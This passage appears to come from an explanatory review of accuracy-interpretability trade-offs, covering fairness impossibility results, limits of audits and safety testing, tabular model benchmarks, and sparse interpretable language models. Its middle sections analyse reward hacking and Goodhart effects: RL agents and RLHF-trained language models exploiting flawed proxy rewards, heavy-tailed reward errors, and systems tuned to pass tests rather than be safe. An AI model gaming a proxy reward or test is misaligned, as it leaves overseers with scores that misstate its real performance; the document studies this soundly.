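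Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a score gives each person their group's base rate. Its mean squared error is 0.23, and people with the same outcome get scores 20 points apart if they are in different groups. If a score had half that error and was also calibrated within groups, the average gap would be 10 points. A fairness adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only turn one kind of disparity into another. Greater accuracy can therefore improve fairness overall, even if it conflicts with a particular criterion. However, disparities in opposite directions cancel in this equation, so the total may be small even when both disparities are large.

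Another reply is that base rates may change in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) assumes that people decide whether to comply with the law partly based on how a model classifies them, and shows that some rules then achieve both equal error rates and an equal PPV. Chouldechova's identity implies that such a rule must equalise the base rates or eliminate false positives. Base rates could take years to change, and the result depends on how people actually respond.

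A more basic reply is that the labels may not measure the right outcome. Data on reoffending usually record whether police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. Suppose 60% of each group reoffends, but police arrest five in six of the reoffenders in group A and only half of those in group B. The recorded base rates will then be 50% and 30%, although the true rates are equal. In that case, the theorem applies to arrests but not to crimes. The developer cannot tell from the arrest data alone whether this has happened, or check error rates against the true outcome.

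In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) concludes more generally that a conflict between two measured properties of a model need not be a conflict between the values behind them. A fairness rule may reduce measured accuracy because it restricts the choice of models, much as a demand for interpretability does in the framework of Dziugaite and colleagues. But if the labels are biased, a model that predicts them less accurately may be both fairer and closer to the truth.

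### Why the checks are never complete

Even if everyone agrees on a fairness criterion and trusts the labels, an auditor still has to decide which groups to compare. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants from each of two equally large ethnic groups, and approves only the men in one group and only the women in the other. Approval rates would be the same for men and women, and the same for both ethnic groups, so neither comparison alone would reveal the problem.

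Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical because the number of groups grows too fast. Ten yes-or-no attributes define $2^{10}=1{,}024$ groups, and twenty define more than a million. With ten attributes, a dataset of 10,000 people has an average of about ten people per group, so one extra mistake changes a group's error rate by about ten percentage points. To estimate an error rate of around 20% to within five points, an auditor needs about 250 people per group, or roughly 250,000 in total if they are evenly spread.

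Testing many groups also causes false alarms. If the auditor applies the usual 5% significance test to each of the 1,024 groups, about 51 will fail by chance even if the model treats everyone alike. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real disparities.

Matsui Smola and Smola study fairness criteria that compare the average of some function of people's data across two groups, such as the share of each group that the model selects. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of such criteria and still fail another. Each new criterion rules out only one way the groups might differ.

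The theorem's standard of fairness is very demanding, because any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion. Many of these differences may be harmless. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, under certain assumptions, adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest possible remaining difference. Passing a checklist can therefore provide evidence of fairness, but it never proves that no important disparity remains.

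Safety tests have a similar limit. Suppose a system fails with probability $q$ in each independent test. The probability of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In a system that people use a million times a day, that could still mean 3,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

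Even this limit applies only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. A million kilometres of driving in dry weather is little evidence of how a car will handle ice. The limit also fails if the developer keeps adjusting the system until it passes the same tests. The test score has then become a target, and the developer may have selected a system that is good at those tests rather than a safe one.

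### What happens when developers select on a proxy

The simplest version of this problem needs no cheating or biased data. Suppose a developer has many candidate models, each with a true value $V$ that nobody can observe, such as how easily people understand it. A proxy gives each candidate a score

$$S=V+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error that is independent of $V$. Assume that both have an average of zero and the same normal distribution. Nothing in the score distinguishes a point of value from a point of error, so on average each contributes half:

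$$E[V\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{2}$$

If the variances differ, the share that comes from value is $\text{Var}(V)/(\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(\varepsilon))$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this effect regressional Goodhart.

Now suppose the developer picks the candidate with the highest score. The expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. If value and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, which gives the following averages:

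| | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen candidate | 2.18 | 3.55 |
| Its true value | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| Its error | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| True value if the developer could see $V$ | 1.54 | 2.51 |

Searching more candidates finds a better one, but it also increases how much the score overstates the winner's value, from 1.09 points with ten candidates to 1.77 with a hundred. Returns also diminish, because the expected maximum with $N$ candidates is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$, a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection.

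In this model, optimising the proxy is still worthwhile, because the true value always rises with the score. But in training experiments the true value sometimes rises and then falls, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

One assumption is that the error is independent of the value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, remove it for normal distributions. If value has variance $a$, error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then at high scores the expected value is about

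$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

times the score. With equal variances the fraction is still one half, whatever the covariance. But it can be negative if the error varies more than the value and tends to be largest when the value is low. For example, weak job applicants might exaggerate the most. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, each extra point of score lowers the expected value by a quarter of a point.

### Why rare, extreme errors are worse

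The other assumption is that extreme errors are very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Financial returns are a common example.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the tail of the error can determine whether selecting for high scores also selects for high value. Suppose that value and error are independent and that the developer accepts only candidates whose score is above a threshold. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected value eventually returns to the average of all candidates, despite their high scores.

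If value and error are both normally distributed, a very high proxy score most likely comes from both being fairly high. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the score most likely comes from one enormous error and an ordinary value.

The benefit can disappear even when a score is exactly right for 99% of candidates. Suppose the values of those candidates have a standard normal distribution. The other 1%, whose values average zero, exploit a flaw that adds a huge amount to their scores. This amount varies so widely that it determines which of them wins, so if any of them are in the pool, the winner's expected value is zero.

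| | Chance that no candidate exploits the flaw | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 90% | 1.39 |
| Best of 100 | 37% | 0.92 |
| Best of 1,000 | less than 0.01% | about 0 |

Checking a few candidates would probably reveal no errors in the score, but a large search would almost certainly pick one whose score is wrong.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can safely be when the error, the difference between the score and the goal, has a thick tail. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.99, the paper suggests accepting no fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are rough, but they show that a score that correlates highly with the goal across all candidates can still be a poor guide to the goal among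 the top scorers. If the error is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 allows far stricter selection.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, as measured by KL divergence. They hope the reward model will remain reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on.

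With heavy-tailed rewards, this penalty may not help. Suppose the language model behaves as before, except that with probability $c/t$ it produces an answer whose reward is above $t$. This raises the average reward by roughly $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of a reward above $t$, then for large $t$ the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

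For an exponential tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows in proportion to $t$, so this limit does not shrink. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly and the limit approaches zero. For example, with $c=1$ and $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, the limit is about 0.14 at $t=100$ but only 0.003 at $t=10{,}000$. So a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty and without any real improvement. The theorem proves that such models exist but does not prove that training will find them.

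Kwa and colleagues then measured the rewards that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails may not explain why over-optimisation has occurred in practice. They suspect it occurs because the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, scores are exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors.

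Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a similar case, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a question and a reward model picks one. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, extra samples help at first and do harm later. For normal distributions, let $r$ be the difference between the two average scores divided by the difference between the two standard deviations. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

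$$n^\star=e^{r^2/2}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about seven answers, but if the larger standard deviation is 1.25, it happens at about 3,000. A small change in the reward model can therefore determine whether a search soon fails or works for most practical purposes. Yano and colleagues propose estimating $n^\star$ from the scores alone and stopping early, but their method assumes that the higher-scoring cluster of answers is correct.

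### When a proxy reward cannot be gamed

All these results depend on how scores and errors are distributed. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy could be safe under any kind of optimisation. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from following it, usually with less weight on later rewards.

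Let $J_1$ be the expected true reward and $J_2$ the expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ improves the proxy while making the true outcome worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans or does not clean each room. It gives no points for the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's preference between two outcomes.

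That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room 50% of the time, which gives an expected true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 1. If it instead cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1.1, while the true reward falls to 1.1.

This is an instance of their main theorem. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still holds when the available policies are limited to those that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or to those that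 act almost without randomness.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. It also extends the main theorem to world models, which agents use to predict the effects of their actions. With a large enough set of policies, an imperfect world model will rank some pair of policies the wrong way round unless it ranks them all correctly or treats them all as equal. For finite sets of policies, a safe but imperfect world model is not guaranteed to exist.

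These theorems set a very high standard, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or the agent would never find them. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but extremely well on the true goal. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward doesn't account for one. They conclude that a learned reward is almost certainly hackable but stress that this does not mean hacking will occur.

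*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what developers worry about. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that, under this definition, hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the existing one. A proxy can pass this test despite many reversed pairs, as long as optimising it leaves people better off than before. But to apply the test, developers need some way to assess the true reward after training, which they lack for goals such as safety and interpretability.

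## Accuracy comparisons on tabular data

Researchers mostly compare the accuracy of interpretable and black-box models on tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as income. They usually found a small gap between interpretable models and older black boxes, though it was large on a few datasets. Tabular foundation models, a new kind of black box, have a clearer lead over interpretable models.

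### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, particularly on structured data with meaningful features. A person's age or number of past loans is a meaningful feature, unlike the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph. Rudin argues that once an analyst has prepared such data well, complex models often predict no better than a short list of rules or a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Rudin had worked on applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had found none that needed a complete black box.

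Rudin also argues that interpretability can make predictions more accurate. Analysts who can read a model may notice that something is wrong with their data, fix it and train a better model. This happened in a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, where the data included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved significantly when the team examined the results, found errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the records were produced, and reprocessed the data. The most accurate models they found were sparse.

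This evidence comes from one project, and Rudin does not compare its results with those of a team that used only black boxes on the same records. A developer could also use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. Benchmarks normally keep each dataset fixed, so they can test whether interpretable models predict as well as black boxes from the same data, but not whether interpretability helps developers improve the data.

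### How sparse trees, GAMs and boosting machines work

Programs such as CART grow a decision tree greedily, one question at a time, so they can miss good trees. Suppose equal numbers of patients take neither of two drugs, only the first, only the second, or both, and the patients who recover are those who take exactly one. Half of the patients on the first drug recover, and so do half of those not on it. The same is true of the second drug, so asking about either drug alone doesn't help predict recovery, but a tree with both questions predicts every outcome.

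Programs for sparse optimal trees minimise the training error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, or end point. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra leaf is worth having only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. There are far too many trees to try one by one, so the programs calculate a limit on how good any tree in a family could be, such as all the trees that begin with a certain question. If that limit is worse than the best tree so far, they discard the family. The final tree is provably the best for the chosen penalty among trees built from a fixed list of yes-or-no questions.

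A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

$$g\big(E[y\mid x]\big)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature. The function $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which contributions add up, which for probabilities is usually the logarithm of the odds. To explain a prediction, a reader looks up the person's value on each curve and adds the results. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out, linear models are a special case of GAMs, in which every curve is a straight line.

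An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from a large number of small trees. Training goes as follows:

1. The program starts by predicting the average outcome for everyone.
2. It calculates the remaining error for each case, trains a small tree to predict these errors from the first feature alone, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the predictions.
3. It does the same with the second feature, using the errors that now remain, and so on through all the features.
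4. It returns to the first feature and repeats the cycle many times.
5. It adds up all the trees for each feature, which gives one curve made of many small steps.

Because each step is small and training cycles through the features, features that carry similar information share the effect. If income and house value both predict repayment, neither curve absorbs the whole effect just because its feature came first. XGBoost, a popular black box, also adds small trees in sequence to correct the remaining errors. But each of its trees can combine several features, so they can't be added up into one curve per feature.

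A plain GAM cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from bicycle rentals. On working days rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, but on days off they peak once, around midday. In CALM, the model it proposes, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A plain GAM has only one curve for the hour. If five days in seven are working days, the curve's value at 8 a.m. would be roughly +141, which is 105 too low on working days and 263 too high on days off.

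EBMs can therefore include terms for selected pairs of features, usually plotted as heat maps. These terms make the model more accurate but harder to read. Part of the hour's effect now depends on another feature, so no single plot shows the hour's full effect. In the CALM experiments, EBMs used about 15 pairs per dataset on average.

### How researchers run a benchmark

A benchmark tests several kinds of model on the same collection of datasets. In cross-validation, researchers divide each dataset into a few parts, train on all but one, test on the part they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They also have to tune each model's settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, by trying many combinations and keeping the one that does best on validation data, which must be separate from the test data.

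Tuning can determine which model is more accurate. IGANN's developers reported that their model, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks, could outperform EBMs, especially on small datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs were often more accurate than IGANN, and attributed the conflicting results to the earlier test's settings, which did not let EBMs use pairs of features.

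Accuracy comparisons also depend on the choice of datasets. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, small size, or the lack of a real prediction task. They ran 16 kinds of model with up to 201 settings each, and they update the leaderboard as new models appear.

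### Comparisons with conventional black boxes

Simple models have long done well in benchmarks. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets.

A more recent study, by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp, compared black boxes with simpler, more explainable models on 90 datasets. The best black box scored higher than the best simple model on 68.89% of them, so the simple model did at least as well on only about 31%. Most of the differences were small, but a few were very large, and on a few other datasets the simple model was far ahead. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a more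 explainable model could replace a black box on almost 70% of the datasets without sacrificing accuracy, which is defensible only if small losses don't count.

The design probably exaggerated the gap in some ways. The simple models were trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with at most seven parts, and the researchers did not try GAMs or optimal trees. They also picked the best model on each side by its test score, which favoured the black boxes because there were more kinds of them. On the other hand, they left out boosted trees such as XGBoost, which are strong on tabular data.

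The gap tended to be larger when no straight boundary could separate the two classes, and smaller when the data were noisy. The effect of noise fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that noise favours simple models. Training a simple model on the best black box's predictions instead of the original labels narrowed the gap slightly.

GAMs are a stronger test of Rudin's claim because they can fit curved patterns. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, over 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. This is evidence against the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on some datasets.

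*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent evidence that either kind of model was better. However, neural networks were not always the most accurate models for tabular data and, according to Erickson and colleagues, have only recently caught up with boosted trees.

Boosted trees beat plain GAMs more often, especially in regression, where the model predicts an amount instead of a category. In the experiments reported in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, XGBoost was more accurate than a plain GAM on 12 of 14 regression datasets and 5 of 10 classification datasets. CALM tries to close this gap by giving a feature several curves, with simple conditions that determine which one applies. The hour of the day might have one curve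 for working days and another for days off. The more conditions CALM may combine, the more of the gap it closes:

| Conditions allowed per curve | Gap closed, regression | Gap closed, classification | Interactions to read, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 37% | 31% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 41% | 9.6 |

These are medians for the datasets on which XGBoost had beaten the GAM. They give a measured version of the falling curve that DARPA drew without data. But they cover only one family of models, and the number of interactions is only a proxy for how hard a model is to understand.

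The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model also depends on which one is chosen. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, on 216 real-world datasets. In regression, EBMs ranked first, and linear models were among the weakest. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was not significantly different from EBMs in a direct comparison. A study whose only interpretable model is linear regression could therefore greatly overstate the loss in accuracy. In classification, EBMs were slightly ahead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

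The optimal sparse trees in this benchmark were slow to train and slightly less accurate than ordinary trees. Their lower accuracy is possible because they are optimal only for the training data. The benchmark included no black boxes, so it does not show whether any of the 16 methods would have matched black boxes in accuracy.

The results cast doubt on attempts to predict where an accuracy gap will appear. In regression, dataset properties such as size and linearity helped to predict which interpretable method would do better, but in classification they were almost no help. The INSEAD and Antwerp findings about noise and curved boundaries also come from classification datasets in the same public repository. The researchers used all 90 datasets to find the pattern, so they had none left to test it on.

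### Predicting ratings from review text

Text doesn't come with columns of meaningful features, so we might expect an interpretable model to lose more accuracy on it than on tabular data. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* by predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews from their words. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, spread equally over the five ratings, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

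The main interpretable model was a logistic regression that used a table of word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in a review but rare in others. The comparison model was BERT, a 2018 language model that reads words in context. Another version of the logistic regression also used BERT's predicted rating as an input.

| Accuracy | Logistic regression | BERT | Logistic regression with BERT's rating |
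|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and accessories | 48.1% | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Office products | 53.8% | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| Car products | 49.9% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| Video games | 50.2% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

BERT was better than the logistic regression in every category, by 2.0 to 5.8 percentage points. But this version of BERT had already been trained on other product reviews, while the logistic regression had only the 10,000 reviews in each dataset. A neural network, also opaque but trained on the same table of word weights as the logistic regression, was at most 1.4 points better than it, and on car products it was 1.8 points worse. Most of BERT's lead therefore seems to come from its earlier training and its use of context. Language models have improved greatly since BERT, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

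Atrey and colleagues also gave each model an interpretability score, which combined the number of parameters with 20 experts' ratings of the simplicity, transparency and explainability of that type of model. Accuracy tended to rise as interpretability fell, but the relationship was weak and had many exceptions. The score reflects experts' opinions of each type of model, and nobody tested whether people could understand the particular models in the study.

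### Tabular foundation models

The strongest challenge to Rudin's claim now comes from tabular foundation models, which are trained on many tables before being applied to the user's data. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and its developers originally trained it only on artificial tables. It takes the user's training examples and the new case as input and outputs a prediction without changing its parameters. TabICL works in a similar way.

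Tabular foundation models are especially good on small datasets, where Erickson and colleagues found that they dominated even without tuning. This weakens the advantage that interpretable models have in theory when data are scarce. Pretraining biases tabular foundation models towards likely patterns, so they can avoid overfitting without being simple.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, compared six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. TabPFN, a foundation model, had the best average rank (1.63), followed by an EBM, which is interpretable (2.26), and XGBoost, a conventional black box (3.30).

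TabArena covers larger datasets too. Its main measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess and is based on how often one model beats another. If one model's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. A second measure, called improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's error, averaged over all datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a recent leaderboard with 99 entries, many of them versions of the same model:

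| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v2, tuned and ensembled | 1,327 | 11.0% |
| TabM (a neural network), default settings | 1,300 | 11.6% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| EBM, default settings | 1,043 | 17.8% |

An ensemble averages the predictions of several versions of a model. Based on the ratings, TabPFN-v2 would beat the best EBM entry on about 73% of datasets. The default EBM is slightly ahead of the default random forest, the method Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

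Improvability gives a better idea of the size of the gap. On average, the best method for a dataset has an error 16.4% lower than that of the best EBM entry. Different methods are best on different datasets, so no single rival on the leaderboard can have a larger average advantage than this. The two improvability figures imply, very roughly, that TabPFN-v2's typical error is 6% lower than the EBM's.

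TabPFN-v2 is no longer the state of the art, with an average rank of 50.5 out of 99 on the leaderboard. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) lists TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabFM among the current competitors. The newsletter article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that second-generation foundation models win about 83% of the time on TabBench V2, a benchmark that compares them with boosted trees and tuned neural networks. The article gives no figures for EBMs, but the newest models probably have a larger lead over EBMs than TabPFN-v2 does.

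The "no trade-off" result therefore does not hold for the best accuracy available in 2026. A weaker version is better supported, since interpretable models are still close to the best black boxes on many datasets, and a developer may reasonably accept a slightly higher error. TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, so the ranking might be different for tasks such as predicting next year's grid failures or loan defaults from old records.

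Foundation models can also help developers build interpretable models. Jia and colleagues fit TabPFN to a dataset, use an explanation method to find which groups of features interact in its predictions, and add the most frequent groups to an EBM. The developer needs the black-box model only during training. When they ranked nine ways of choosing interactions by the accuracy of the resulting EBMs, this method had an average rank of 3.52 in regression, compared with 4.64 for the standard method. The EBM that came second to TabPFN in their comparison included four interactions chosen this way, so the method reduced TabPFN's lead but did not eliminate it. Some interactions may also involve three features, which makes them hard to show on a single chart.

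### What average scores hide

An Elo rating counts a narrow win the same as a large one. As *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains, TabArena uses Elo partly because it gives every task equal influence, whatever the scale of the errors. However, a model with a respectable rating can still fail badly on one task.

The bicycle data show how large such a failure can be. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) measured the typical error of several models in rentals per hour. A linear model had an error of 141.9, and an EBM with one curve per feature had an error of 99.8. Allowing the EBM to use pairs of features reduced its error to 49.4. The better of two black boxes, XGBoost and a neural network, had an error of 40.6, so a developer who insisted on one curve per feature would get more than twice the black box's error.

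On a diabetes dataset, the same choices made little difference. Koike scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The linear model scored 0.825 and the EBM with pairs 0.831. An average over such different datasets is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost on any one of them, so developers have to train both kinds of model on their own data.

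The benchmarks also count a model as interpretable because of its type, without checking whether people can understand the trained model. The INSEAD and Antwerp researchers limited models to seven parts, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* allowed trees six questions deep, which can have 64 leaves. TabArena sets no size limit and tunes EBMs for accuracy alone. Its entries are also ensembles, so a reader might have to inspect several sets of curves for an EBM instead of one.

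Koike argues that the curves and heat maps of an EBM are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. He proposes BAM, which allows only pairwise terms shaped like a single smooth hill or valley. On the bicycle data, BAM with 15 of these terms had an error of 66.0, about 63% higher than that of the best black box, while the error of the EBM with pairs was 22% higher. The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model on this dataset is therefore greater if people need shapes as simple as BAM's. On three classification datasets, BAM's scores were at most 0.017 below those of an EBM with pairs.

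## Language models trained to be interpretable

Sparse trees and GAMs are easy to read partly because the columns in their input tables already have meanings. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the effect of each token depends on those around it. To make such a model interpretable, developers have to make its internal parts meaningful, which they can try to do by adding a constraint to training.

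Two recent papers seem to disagree about how much performance is lost by training language models to be interpretable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that weight sparsity made models either less capable or far more compute-intensive. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, reported a small performance loss that does not grow with scale.

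### Why ordinary language models are hard to read

A neural network is made of neurons, simple units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and output a number called an activation. The network would be much easier to interpret if each neuron represented one concept, but neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

A common explanation is superposition. As Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, describe it, training pushes a network to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with these patterns of activation:

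$$(1,\,0),\qquad\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pattern and adding the results. If only the first concept is present, the three checks give 1, −½ and −½, so only the concept that is present gives a positive result. The checks also work when any two concepts are present, but if all three are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost.

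Sharing neurons therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if the concepts rarely occur together. But someone who looks at the first neuron will find it active for all three concepts, and a real network may have thousands of such neurons.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce this sharing by limiting the number of connections. A language model's usual training loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct next token. They minimised this loss under a limit on the number of non-zero weights:

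$$\min_\theta\;L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\theta\|_0\le k$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of non-zero parameters. The problem has the same form as the price of interpretability that Bertsimas and colleagues defined, with $\|\theta\|_0$ as the interpretability score.

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many different calculations.

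To test whether the models had become easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to each in a different way.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task, a circuit being the part of the network that carries out one behaviour. The search worked as follows:

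1. They divided the model into nodes, such as single neurons, joined by edges, which are the non-zero weights.
2. They gave each node a switch. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation, so it could no longer carry information about the particular input.
3. A second round of training adjusted the switches, but not the weights, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of active nodes.
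4. They kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which is about what a model would get if it always gave the right answer a probability of 86%.

The circuits in sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, switching off only the nodes in a circuit, and the model did much worse on the task. By this measure, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, though Gao and colleagues say that switching nodes off is an imperfect test.

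### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons and an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. For each earlier token $j$, the head computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The current token supplies a query $q$, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values:

$$\sum_j a_jv_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{qk_j}}{\sum_i e^{qk_i}}$$

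Tokens with larger keys get more weight if the query is positive. The circuit uses this mechanism to find the opening quotation mark and copy its type:

1. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks. Its activation is positive for both single and double marks.
2. Another neuron detects the type. Its activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, the attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second neuron's output as the value.
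4. The final token always has a positive query, so the head gives most weight to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive output leads to a double closing mark, and a negative output leads to a single one.

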